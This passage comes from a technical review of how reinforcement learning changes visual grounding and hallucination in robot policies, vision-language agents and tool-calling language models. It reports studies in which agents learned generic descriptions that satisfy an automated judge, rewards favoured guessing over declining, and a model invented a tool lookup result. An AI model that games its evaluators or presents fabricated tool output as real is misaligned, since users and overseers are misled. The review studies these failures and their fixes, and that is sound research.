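| GR00T-N1.5, LIBERO-PRO | 40.3% | 43.2% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, LIBERO-PRO | 48.2% | 50.1% |

The average gain is 4.0 points. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the gain came almost entirely from tests with changed goals or target objects, where success rose from 6.8 to 18.8 percent. Success fell slightly with changed wording, positions and surroundings. In a test where a real robot had to put a pear in a bowl, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 19 of 40 attempts with STAR and 17 of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

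Fading visual evidence may not fully explain these gains. When Zhao and colleagues used a fixed $\beta$ with OpenVLA, the best average was 31.6 percent, barely above the unmodified model's 30.3 percent, so most of the improvement depended on adjusting $\beta$ to the arm's motion. They did not measure object awareness in the original VLMs, so it is unclear whether the late-layer drop came from pretraining or robot training.

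### What RL could change

If a policy can pass the kitchen island on either side, RL would probably reduce collisions, since they earn no reward. It could do so by making the action head steeper or by abandoning one route, because a reward for reaching the microwave doesn't favor keeping both. This is an inference from Soh and Lim's theorem, which applies to any policy of this form, however it was trained. RL can improve the compromise between variety and safety, but avoiding that compromise altogether requires a different policy design.

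A KL penalty would make the policy less likely to abandon a route. Both routes earn the same reward, so the best policy, under the formula given earlier, keeps the reference policy's odds between them. With $\beta=0.5$ and a reward of 1 for success, that policy would collide about 1.2 percent of the time, down from 8 percent. The action head would have to become about seven times as steep to reach that rate while still using both routes equally.

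RL could also reduce errors in precise contacts by rewarding movements that succeed, provided the policy already succeeds occasionally. RL does not change the number of refinement steps, which engineers set. On long tasks, small improvements at each step would matter a great deal. In the earlier 80-step example, cutting the error rate per step from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would roughly double the chance of success.

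Ordinary RL is unlikely to teach a robot to reject a command about an absent object. If training contains only valid instructions, the robot never encounters such a command. If training includes impossible instructions but rewards only completed tasks, every attempt at them receives zero reward, and methods such as GRPO and RIPT-VLA get no learning signal from a group of equal rewards. The reward would have to favour keeping still or refusing. Even then, RL could reinforce these responses only if the policy sometimes produced them, and none of the checkpoints that Jang and colleagues tested with an empty instruction ever kept still. A developer would therefore probably need some SFT on refusals, as in IVA, before RL could improve the behaviour.

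RL can more easily correct weak visual grounding when the reward depends on grounding. If the target's position varies during training, a policy that attends too little to the target will miss it and lose reward. If the target is always in the same place, the policy can succeed by memorizing the position, so the reward doesn't favor greater use of the image. One way to test this would be to measure object awareness layer by layer in OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA, which differ only in the added RL stage.

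## Vision-language agents whose reasoning stops matching the scene

Unlike most VLAs, some agents write out their reasoning before each action, so anyone can compare it with the image. Even before RL, language models make plans that involve objects absent from the scene. RL that rewards only the actions can also reduce the reasoning to a template that hardly depends on the image. Researchers have lessened this second problem by supervising the reasoning and by training agents to recover from their own mistakes.

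### Planning around absent objects before RL

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a household task and a text list of the objects in the scene. The models had to translate the task into formal goals, such as the soap being inside the washing machine, for other software to turn into actions. To provoke hallucinations, the researchers built 2,574 prompts in which the task and the scene did not match. They added an absent object to the instruction, removed an object the task needed, renamed objects with synonyms, or replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one. In the last case, the scene contained nothing the task required, so the right response was to make no plan.

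The team tested 12 models in two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The table shows some of the VirtualHome results. The first two columns show what share of the objects in the model's goals were not in the scene. The last column shows what share of the missing objects the model wrote into its goals anyway.

| Model | Absent objects, original scene | Absent objects, unrelated scene | Missing objects used, unrelated scene |
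|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen-14B | 3.6% | 50.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 37.6% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 36.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 14.4% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 36.0% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3% | 18.4% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 6.0% | 20.1% |

In BEHAVIOR, where the instructions are closer to the formal goals, the models used between 0 and 26 percent of the missing objects.

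With thinking switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at ignoring objects added to the instruction and at handling synonyms. But it was worse when needed objects were missing, perhaps because it used the extra reasoning to find a way to complete the task. Feedback helped only partly, since Qwen-14B still used 42 percent of the missing objects in its revised goals after researchers told it which ones it had hallucinated.

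Some of the errors that Chakraborty and colleagues count are harmless. One instruction was not to bump into a printer that wasn't there, and they counted the model's goal of not touching it as a hallucination. But a plan can also be wrong without mentioning anything absent. When asked to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, one model turned on the shower.

Most of these tests used text, so they measure planning rather than visual perception. In a smaller test, three VLMs received instructions altered to mention an object that was not in the scene. They used that object in 32 to 47 percent of cases when given only an image of the scene, and in 24 to 36 percent when given both the image and the text list.

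Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *VAGUEBENCH*, tested a different weakness in VLM agents, using GPT-4o and open models with about 72 billion weights. They removed unnecessary wording from 1,303 instructions, so that "heat up the bread with the microwave" became "heat the bread". Across six agents, the shortened instructions reduced success by about 20 percent and led agents to return an empty plan 54 percent more often. An empty plan is correct for impossible tasks in HEAL but wrong here, so a fix that only makes agents readier to refuse would improve their HEAL score and lower their VAGUEBENCH score. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, and neither study involved RL.

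### How RL4VLM trains an agent that reasons in text

*Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced RL4VLM. At each step, the VLM receives an image and a prompt that describes the task and lists the legal actions. It writes out its reasoning, called the thought, and then an action. A program extracts the action and carries it out, or picks a legal action at random if it finds none. The environment returns a reward, and PPO updates the whole model.

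PPO needs the probability of each action, but the model's output is mostly thought. Zhai and colleagues therefore weight the two parts separately:

$$\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,v^{\text{in}}_t)=\lambda\log\pi_\theta(v^{\text{tht}}_t\mid o_t,v^{\text{in}}_t)+\log\pi_\theta(v^{\text{act}}_t\mid o_t,v^{\text{in}}_t,v^{\text{tht}}_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the image, $v^{\text{in}}_t$ the prompt, $v^{\text{tht}}_t$ the thought tokens and $v^{\text{act}}_t$ the action tokens. Thoughts are long, so their log-probability is large and negative. In the hardest card game, the thought's log-probability averaged −37.6 and the action's rounded to 0.0. Without a weight $\lambda$ below 1, the thought's term would dominate the sum. Zhai and colleagues found that $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.5 usually worked best, and that training on a simple number game failed at 0.1 or below and at 0.7 or above.

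The weight also changes PPO's clipping, because the ratio between the new and old probabilities becomes

$$\rho_t=\left(\frac{p^{\text{new}}_{\text{tht}}}{p^{\text{old}}_{\text{tht}}}\right)^{\lambda}\frac{p^{\text{new}}_{\text{act}}}{p^{\text{old}}_{\text{act}}}$$

If the clipping limit is 1.1 and the action's probability stays the same, a thought with a positive advantage can become 10 percent more likely in one round at $\lambda=1$ and 21 percent more likely at $\lambda=0.5$.

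When an action's log-probability given the thought is near zero, the thought almost completely determines the action. PPO can then change the agent's behaviour only by changing its thoughts, yet the reward depends only on the action. For example, the model may misread three of four cards but read the 10 correctly and play it, which is legal. If that turns out better than average, PPO makes the whole thought more likely, including the three misread cards.

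Zhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning (RL) to train LLaVA-v1.6-mistral-7B, an open vision-language model, after supervised fine-tuning on each task. The tasks were ALFWorld, a simulated household, and four games with numbers or cards. The figures after RL are the best from each training run.

| Task | After SFT | After RL | After RL without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumberLine: move a number to a target | 24.8% | 89.4% | 26.9% |
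| EZPoints: make 12 from two cards | 23.0% | 50.0% | 29.9% |
| Blackjack | 23.1% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| Points24: make 24 from four cards | 2.6% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| ALFWorld | 17.7% | 21.7% | 16.3% |

Written reasoning was essential in NumberLine and EZPoints, but RL did not improve performance on Points24. Zhai and colleagues attributed most failures on Points24 to misread cards or faulty reasoning.

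### Thought collapse in the 24-points game

*GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened to the model's thoughts in Points24. The agent builds a formula one symbol at a time and must use each of the four cards once. It earns 10 points if the formula equals 24 and loses 1 point for a wrong formula or for each illegal move, such as playing a number that is not on the cards. A game lasts up to 20 steps.

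During RL, the models' thoughts quickly lost their variety. Later checkpoints wrote that they should append "10" to the formula, regardless of the cards or the formula. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse. It happened in LLaVA models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and doubling training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps did not help.

One of their recorded games shows this collapse in the model's thoughts. The cards never change during a game, but in ten steps the model listed seven different hands, all of which included a 10. It began with an opening bracket, the 10 and a minus sign, all legal. It then tried to append 7, 8, 8, 8, 7, 2 and 7 to the formula, none of which was available, and lost a point each time. Illegal moves don't change the formula, so the image was the same in those seven steps. Each thought still followed the same template of four card values, an equation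 and the next symbol. Four of the nine complete equations did not equal 24. The first, $(10-5)\times4+8$, equals 28.

In ALFWorld, an agent that had to put a keychain in a safe kept writing that the image gave no useful information and that it should look around, and then chose "look" again.

### Inherited or introduced by RL

Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to RL itself. The reward depends only on the action, so nothing corrects a false thought, and errors build up over a long game. As evidence, they report that neither a larger model nor longer training prevented the collapse, and that it rarely occurred in the three simpler games, where a few correct moves are enough to win and the reward gives more guidance.

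This does not show that the starting checkpoint was sound. The larger model comes from the same family as the smaller one and may share its weaknesses in reading images. The starting checkpoint's average score in Points24 was −15.3. Since each illegal move loses 1 point and an episode has at most 20 steps, about three quarters of its moves must already have been illegal. After RL, the score was −12.95 and the success rate had hardly changed, from 3.0 to 2.5 percent, so RL did not introduce most of the wrong moves.

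Models can also repeat their answers before RL training. In *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL models that they had not trained further to point to an item in a table, then showed them where they had pointed and asked them to correct it. The 3-billion-parameter model repeated its earlier answer in 77 percent of attempts, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so in 58 percent.

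Results from ALFWorld suggest that weak perception contributes to the collapse. Zhai and colleagues gave the agent a text description of each scene along with the image, and RL raised success from 18 to 22 percent. Wei and colleagues removed the descriptions because agents relied on them and neglected the images. In that setup, the starting checkpoint succeeded 6 percent of the time and the best checkpoint after RL succeeded 4 percent. Wei and colleagues also added a history of past actions, so the two setups differ in more than the descriptions.

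Most likely, the misreading carried over from the starting checkpoint and RL introduced the loss of variety. Counting the cards the agent identifies correctly in its thoughts before and after RL would test this directly, but Wei and colleagues do not report that count.

### Correcting thoughts during training

GTR, short for Guided Thought Reinforcement, adds a second model that corrects the agent's thoughts. At each step, GPT-4o checks whether the agent has read the image correctly and reasoned soundly, and rewrites the thought if it has not. In Points24, it can also run a program that finds every formula equal to 24. Training then minimises

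$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(s,a)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(s,\hat v^{\text{tht}})$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $\hat v^{\text{tht}}$ the corrected thought. The second term is the ordinary SFT loss on the corrected thought, so the agent copies the corrector's reasoning but still learns from reward which actions work. As in DAgger, the method keeps all past corrections and continues to train on them.

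| Model | Success in Points24 |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 3.0% |
| RL4VLM | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% |
| Copying corrected thoughts, no RL | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o with the formula program | 13.5% |
| GTR | 17.5% |

GTR did better than its own corrector, so RL added something beyond copying, but most of the gain over RL4VLM came from the corrected thoughts. Its success rate remained low, although some hands have no solution. In ALFWorld without text descriptions, GTR succeeded 17 percent of the time and RL4VLM 4 percent.

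The correction had to be detailed. When a VLM only scored each thought, the agent's rewards rose somewhat but its success rate did not. Performance also did not improve when GPT-4o had no access to the formula program. Copying GPT-4o's actions as well as its thoughts made results worse, because GPT-4o sometimes hallucinated and approved thoughts that did not match the action.

The correction also had to continue throughout training. When Wei and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the SFT loss, the agent made less progress and its thoughts showed signs of collapsing again. But Poyarkov and colleagues could gradually reduce the pull towards demonstrations to zero in their robot experiments without harm. One possible reason is that a robot's movements affect its reward directly, so RL alone can maintain them, whereas a thought can be false and still lead to a rewarded action.

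### Rewarding accurate descriptions and predictions

In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept RL but changed what it rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on five tasks and first compared formats for the agent's thought. The agent could write no thought, reason freely, describe the current state, predict the next state, or both describe the current state and predict the next. The overall score covers all five tasks, including Sokoban, where the agent pushes boxes to targets, FrozenLake, where it crosses a grid without falling into holes, and a task where it reproduces an image in code.

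| Training and format | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation | Robot arm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| No thought | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Free reasoning | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Describe current state | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Predict next state | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Describe and predict | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
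| Describe and predict, full method | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Free reasoning did fairly well even though its reward did not depend on whether the thoughts were true, so thought collapse is not inevitable when RL rewards only actions and format. An agent that only described the current state could not complete any robot-arm task.

The full method adds a reward for accuracy at each turn:

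$$r^{\text{reason}}_t=\beta_s\,\mathbb{I}(\hat s_t,s_t)+\beta_w\,\mathbb{I}(\hat s_{t+1},s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the true state according to the simulator, $\hat s_t$ is the agent's description of it, and $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the agent's prediction of the next state. The function $\mathbb{I}$ scores how well the agent's text matches the simulator's state, and both weights are 0.5. Wang and colleagues first tried CLIP for this scoring, but it was not sensitive enough to spatial detail, so they then used a language model to compare the agent's text with the simulator's data.

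They also changed how PPO assigns credit. PPO first calculates an advantage for each turn and then spreads it over that turn's tokens, so an accurate description early in a long episode gets its own credit. Used alone, this change gave inconsistent gains and sometimes made training unstable. The accuracy reward alone helped consistently, but less than the two together.

On the robot-arm tasks, agents with and without these additions did about equally well in training, though the full method did better in new test scenes. However, its agents sometimes learned generic descriptions that satisfied the judge with little about the particular scene, a risk that also arises when a VLM supplies the reward. Responses became shorter and more uniform during training, with or without the accuracy reward. Uniform wording is not necessarily a fault, since a short template can still contain the right positions.

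### Practising recovery from errors

Tang and colleagues studied a related skill, using visual feedback to correct an answer. In their version of FrozenLake, the model proposes a path, receives the map with that path drawn on it, and either revises the path or accepts it. They first taught the models this procedure with SFT on examples of corrected mistakes, then compared ordinary GRPO with their own method, VRRL. Training used maps with three to five squares per side, and the tests added maps with six and seven squares per side.

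| Model and training | Familiar sizes | Larger maps | Drop | Turns on larger maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, SFT | 81.2% | 25.9% | 55.3 points | 3.51 |
| Then GRPO | 85.2% | 26.0% | 59.2 points | 2.00 |
| Then VRRL instead | 83.9% | 39.2% | 44.7 points | 3.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, SFT | 86.9% | 40.8% | 46.1 points | 4.57 |
| Then GRPO | 87.9% | 36.0% | 51.9 points | 2.00 |
| Then VRRL instead | 89.1% | 52.2% | 36.9 points | 4.64 |

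Two turns means one proposal followed by acceptance, so GRPO removed the habit of revising. RL clearly introduced this weakness, because the starting checkpoint did revise its answers. On familiar maps the first proposal was usually right, and revising earned little extra reward. The loss mattered on larger maps, where the 4-billion-weight model had gained 11 points from revising before GRPO.

VRRL changes GRPO in three ways. The first, random turn masking, picks a random turn $k$ in an attempt of $T$ turns and updates the policy only on the turns from there on:

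$$\sum_{t=k}^{T}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t$$

If an attempt starts on a wrong path and ends on the right one, ordinary GRPO reinforces both. With masking, turn $t$ of $T$ counts toward the update with probability $t/T$. In a four-turn attempt, a mistake in the first turn therefore affects the update a quarter of the time, while the final turn always does.

VRRL also stores failed attempts and starts new ones from the point just before the model accepted its wrong answer. These stored failures give the policy mistakes to learn from as it improves and makes fewer of its own. Finally, VRRL gives partial reward to an attempt that ends in a wrong answer if its revisions moved closer to the correct one.

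On larger maps, revision raised VRRL's success by 13.6 points for the smaller model and 23.0 points for the larger one. The best results required all three changes. With stored failures alone, the agent in the pointing task went back to answering once and stopping.

GRPO was less harmful in that pointing task. For the 7-billion-weight model, it raised average success on unfamiliar tables and charts from 49.9 to 73.2 percent and reduced the drop relative to familiar tables from 35 to 26 points. VRRL reached 78.4 percent, with a drop of 21 points. Both tasks show the model exactly what its answer looks like in the image, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks do not.

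### When a video model stops using the video

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) tracks how RL changes a model's use of its visual input over time. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers multiple-choice questions about videos and does not act as an agent. Xu trained it with GRPO and regularly tested it on unfamiliar questions, once with the normal video and once with its frames shuffled. The shortcut score is the share of answers that are the same in both versions.

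When RL rewarded only correct answers and format, the share of answers that ignored the order of the video frames stayed at 0.75 to 0.78 for about 16 steps, then rose to about 0.91 soon after step 24. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve. Xu describes the early model as sensitive to the video, but about three quarters of its answers already ignored frame order, so RL amplified a tendency the model had from the start.

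Xu then added a penalty for answers that are correct but do not change when the frames are shuffled:

$$r=0.9\,a+0.1\,f-\lambda\,a\,\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_{\text{shuffled}}=\hat y_{\text{normal}}\big]$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the right format, and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty. The last column below shows all correct answers minus the unchanged correct ones.

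| Penalty $\lambda$ | Shortcut score | Correct | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

A strong penalty pushed the shortcut score well below its starting level. Accuracy also fell, which Xu interprets as the model losing correct answers it had reached without watching the video. The reward is another possible explanation. At $\lambda=1$, a correct answer that ignores frame order earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The model can therefore earn more by answering incorrectly when a single frame is enough to answer the question. Correct answers that depended on frame order rose only from 4 to 17 percent of the total.

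The penalty's effect also depended on when it was introduced. Xu applied it at $\lambda=1$ for 50 steps to checkpoints from the unpenalised run. Starting before the sudden rise brought the shortcut score down to 0.60, but starting well after it left the score between 0.78 and 0.88. In a 150-step run with the penalty from the beginning, the score rose to 0.89 and later fell to 0.67, so a late penalty might also work if it were applied for more than 50 steps.

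### Separating perception errors from decision errors

An agent that fails at Points24 may have misread the cards or may be bad at arithmetic, and its success rate alone cannot distinguish the two. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, separated such errors in an agent that plays Pac-Man. They divide the agent's work into interpreting the image, keeping track of the game and choosing a move:

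$$z_t=V_\theta(o_t),\qquad m_t=U(m_{t-1},z_t,e_t),\qquad a_t=\pi_\phi(o_t,m_t,\mathcal{C}_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the agent's reading of the image $o_t$, $m_t$ is its memory, $e_t$ is the feedback from the game, and $\mathcal{C}_t$ is a list of suggested routes, if the agent has one. A misread image can corrupt the memory and affect later moves even if the agent reads every later image correctly.

To study decisions separately from vision, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B each maze as text. It cleared none of 96 games on eight mazes kept out of training, so perfect input was not enough. RL with gradually harder mazes raised this to 78 of 96, or 81 percent. But two checkpoints from this training, which had cleared 77 and 61 games at that level, cleared none at the next, where the mazes were larger and had a different layout.

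Some of that training started from positions saved shortly before the agent died, much as VRRL starts from stored failures. This made the training results look too good. In one batch the agent cleared all 192 games, but 96 of the 132 games that started from saved positions at the hardest level began with 15 or fewer of the original 118 pellets left. VRRL's tests avoid this problem because they start from the beginning.

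The perception task required the model to copy screenshots into text with every square correct. Accuracy was 48.2 percent after training the image encoder on mazes of one size, 75.5 percent after training it on several sizes, and 80.4 percent after further training of the language layers. The team froze the language layers during the first part of this training so that the model could not lower its loss by memorising layouts in those layers.

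They then kept the weights fixed and changed only the software around the model, which suggests routes, checks them for danger and carries out the chosen one. In games with three extra lives on one map, better checks and a rule to keep following the chosen route raised the number of successes from 40 to 62 out of 64. An agent's success rate may therefore change for reasons unrelated to its perception or policy.

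The RL in this study used text, so the study does not show how RL affects the reading of images. But the same method would help explain thought collapse. Giving the Points24 agent the card values as text, before and after RL, would show how much of its failure comes from misreading the cards.

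## Language agents that call tools that do not exist

A language agent acts by writing the name and arguments of a software tool in a fixed format. A program then runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. A tool hallucination is a call to a tool that does not exist or does not suit the task, or an answer falsely presented as the result of such a call. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found that RL raised one model's rate of tool hallucination from 35 to 90 percent while making it better at its training tasks. In later experiments with other models, RL raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on the training data and which behavior was rewarded.

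### Tests with no suitable tool

Yin and colleagues built their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, from 296 tools, such as one that looks up a restaurant's address. In one test, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an unrelated tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The team removed questions that a model could answer from memory, so the right response is always to say that the tool is missing. They used DeepSeek-R1 to judge the responses. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote that it had looked up the Blue Elephant Restaurant and gave its address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville.

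The team trained this model with GRPO on SynTool, a synthetic dataset in which every task comes with the tools needed to solve it, and based the reward only on the outcome. They tested a checkpoint every 100 steps, and both hallucination rates rose with the task reward. The table also includes a control and two attempted fixes.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No tool available | Only a distractor | Task reward |
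|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After RL | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| After RL without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After RL, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After RL and then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The starting checkpoint already hallucinated in a third to a half of cases, so RL amplified an existing weakness. The prompts may have made the rates higher than they would be in a real product. In the first test, the system prompt did not mention that there were no tools, and in the second it told the model to call functions if needed.

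### What the controls rule out

Both hallucination rates also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools, which suggests that overfitting to tool use is not the only cause. General damage to instruction following also seems an unlikely explanation, because after training on SynTool the model lost only 2.6 points on one test of instruction following and 1.4 on another, and it gained 10 points on BFCL Multi-Turn, a separate test of tool use.

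In a third control, the model called tools without writing out any reasoning first. Hallucination rose much less, and Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the increase. However, this model also learned less, with its reward rising by 0.06 compared with 0.23 for the model that reasoned. For each 0.01 of reward gained, the no-tool rate rose by about 1.1 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it, so the difference in learning probably explains only part of the gap. A fairer comparison would use a checkpoint from the reasoning run with a reward of 0.28, the same as the model without reasoning.

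Reasoning can increase hallucination even when the weights stay the same. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off, and switching it on raised Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate with a distractor from 36.2 to 56.8 percent. The other changes in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B were between 1 and 4 points, which could be chance with 296 questions. But in all eight pairs of models or settings that Yin and colleagues compared, the version with more reasoning did worse on both tests.

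### Changes inside the model

To see what RL had changed internally, Yin and colleagues compared the model's activations before and after training on GSM8K. They used centred kernel alignment:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

$K$ contains the similarity between each pair of inputs in a layer's representations in the original model, and $L$ contains the same for the trained model. HSIC measures how well two such sets of similarities agree, so the result is 1 if the layer still relates the inputs to each other as it did before. The result stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for questions about tools.

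*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes this collapse as the mechanism behind the hallucinations, but the evidence is too weak to establish that. In the model trained on SynTool, which hallucinated most, the scores for tool tasks and mathematics problems fell together, to about 0.87 in the first layers, so the disruption was not specific to tool tasks. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete causal account.

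Yin and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell correct responses from hallucinated ones using the model's activations. The best classifiers used the running total that each layer passes to the next, from layer 20 onwards, and were right about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Classifiers that used the separate contributions of a layer's attention or MLP parts barely beat chance. They suggest that small differences accumulate across layers.

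### Why outcome rewards favour a guess

A simpler explanation is that guessing earns more reward than refusing. Suppose an agent is unsure which call is right, and a guess succeeds a quarter of the time. If a successful guess earns 1, while a failed guess and an honest refusal both earn 0, then guessing earns 0.25 on average and refusing earns 0.

In a GRPO group of eight attempts, four might decline and four might guess, with one guess succeeding. The group's average reward is 0.125. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

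| Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 successful guess | 1 | +0.875 | +0.875 |
| 3 failed guesses | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| 4 refusals | 0 | −0.125 | −0.500 |

The guesses have a combined advantage of +0.5 and the refusals −0.5, so the update favours guessing. If a failed guess cost $c$ instead of nothing, guessing would pay only when its chance of success $q$ satisfied

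$$q-(1-q)\,c>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c=1$, the agent should guess only if it is more likely than not to succeed.

Guessing can never succeed on SimpleToolHalluBench, so the incentive to guess must act during training, and the habit must then carry over to the benchmark. This explanation fits Yin and colleagues' findings, because the tasks in both SynTool and GSM8K have solutions and refusing them never earns a reward. But they did not test the explanation by adding unsolvable tasks.

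### Models that stop declining unanswerable problems

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran that test in mathematics. They used PPO to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 problems, mostly from competitions. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. After ordinary RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 8 percent of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP dataset, down from 30 percent. All four models declined less often after RL, but none had declined often before it, so here too RL amplified an existing weakness.

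The model o3-mini created unanswerable problems for training by removing or blurring information in ordinary ones. One problem asks which number someone erased from a list of consecutive integers, given the average of the rest. Without the detail that the list starts at 1, the problem has no single answer. A model trained with ordinary RL assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table gives results after RL without and with this change.

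| Model | Declined, UMWP | Declined, SelfAware | Average accuracy, five answerable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |

SelfAware consists of factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens live. Song and colleagues take their SelfAware results as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all five sets of answerable questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to decline every factual question would score just as well on SelfAware, so testing their claim requires answerable factual questions.

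The smallest model learned to decline reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30 percent of training. Larger shares cost more accuracy. At 50 percent, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55 to 45 percent and Llama's from 36 to 25. The reward helps explain why. If a share $u$ of the problems is unanswerable and the model cannot tell which, declining earns $u$ on average. Answering earns $(1-u)p$, where $p$ is the chance of solving an answerable problem. Declining pays more when

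$$p<\frac{u}{1-u}$$

At $u=0.1$ this applies only to problems the model would solve less than 11 percent of the time. At $u=0.3$ the threshold is 43 percent, and at $u=0.5$ it is always better to decline. The models did not decline that often, presumably because they could often tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. Some of the loss may also come from faulty data. When two of the authors checked 300 of o3-mini's problems, about 13 percent were not properly unanswerable, and training on those teaches a model to decline problems it could solve.

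### Rewarding each step for accuracy

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, propose three other reasons why rewarding only the final answer might cause hallucination. The first is noisy learning. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the update is zero most of the time and occasionally large. Relative to the average update, the noise has size

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is about 10 when $p=0.01$. Their second reason is that the model has to keep its outputs varied in order to find correct answers, and more varied outputs are more likely to include false ones. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so nothing moves it away from that answer.

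The third reason explains why an error would persist through RL but not why errors would become more common. The second shows only that the model needs variety to keep learning, and in practice RL often reduces that variety. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) cites several studies in which RL made outputs less varied. None of the three reasons involves the incentive to guess.

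Li and Ng's repair, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), does not depend on these explanations. It splits the model's reasoning into sentences, and a separate model compares each sentence $z_j$ with passages from Wikipedia. The sentence scores $f(z_j)=1$ if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The average score is added to the reward for the final answer, and GRPO calculates the advantage $A_i$ of each attempt as usual. FSPO then adjusts the advantage for the words in each sentence:

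$$\hat A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}-A_i & \text{if } A_i>0 \text{ and } f(z_j)=-1,\ \text{or } A_i<0 \text{ and } f(z_j)=1\\ A_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If an attempt has an advantage of 1.2 but includes a false sentence, the words in that sentence get an advantage of −1.2. If an attempt has an advantage of −0.8, the words in a true sentence get +0.8. This addresses a problem also seen in thought collapse, where rewarding only the action leaves false reasoning uncorrected.

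Li and Ng trained on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 35.7 to 75.5 percent, and its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 38.2 to 58.4 percent. FSPO also did better than GRPO with the same data, whether or not GRPO's overall reward included the factuality score. FSPO needs reliable evidence for every training question, which limits where developers can use it.

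### The dispute over RL and hallucination

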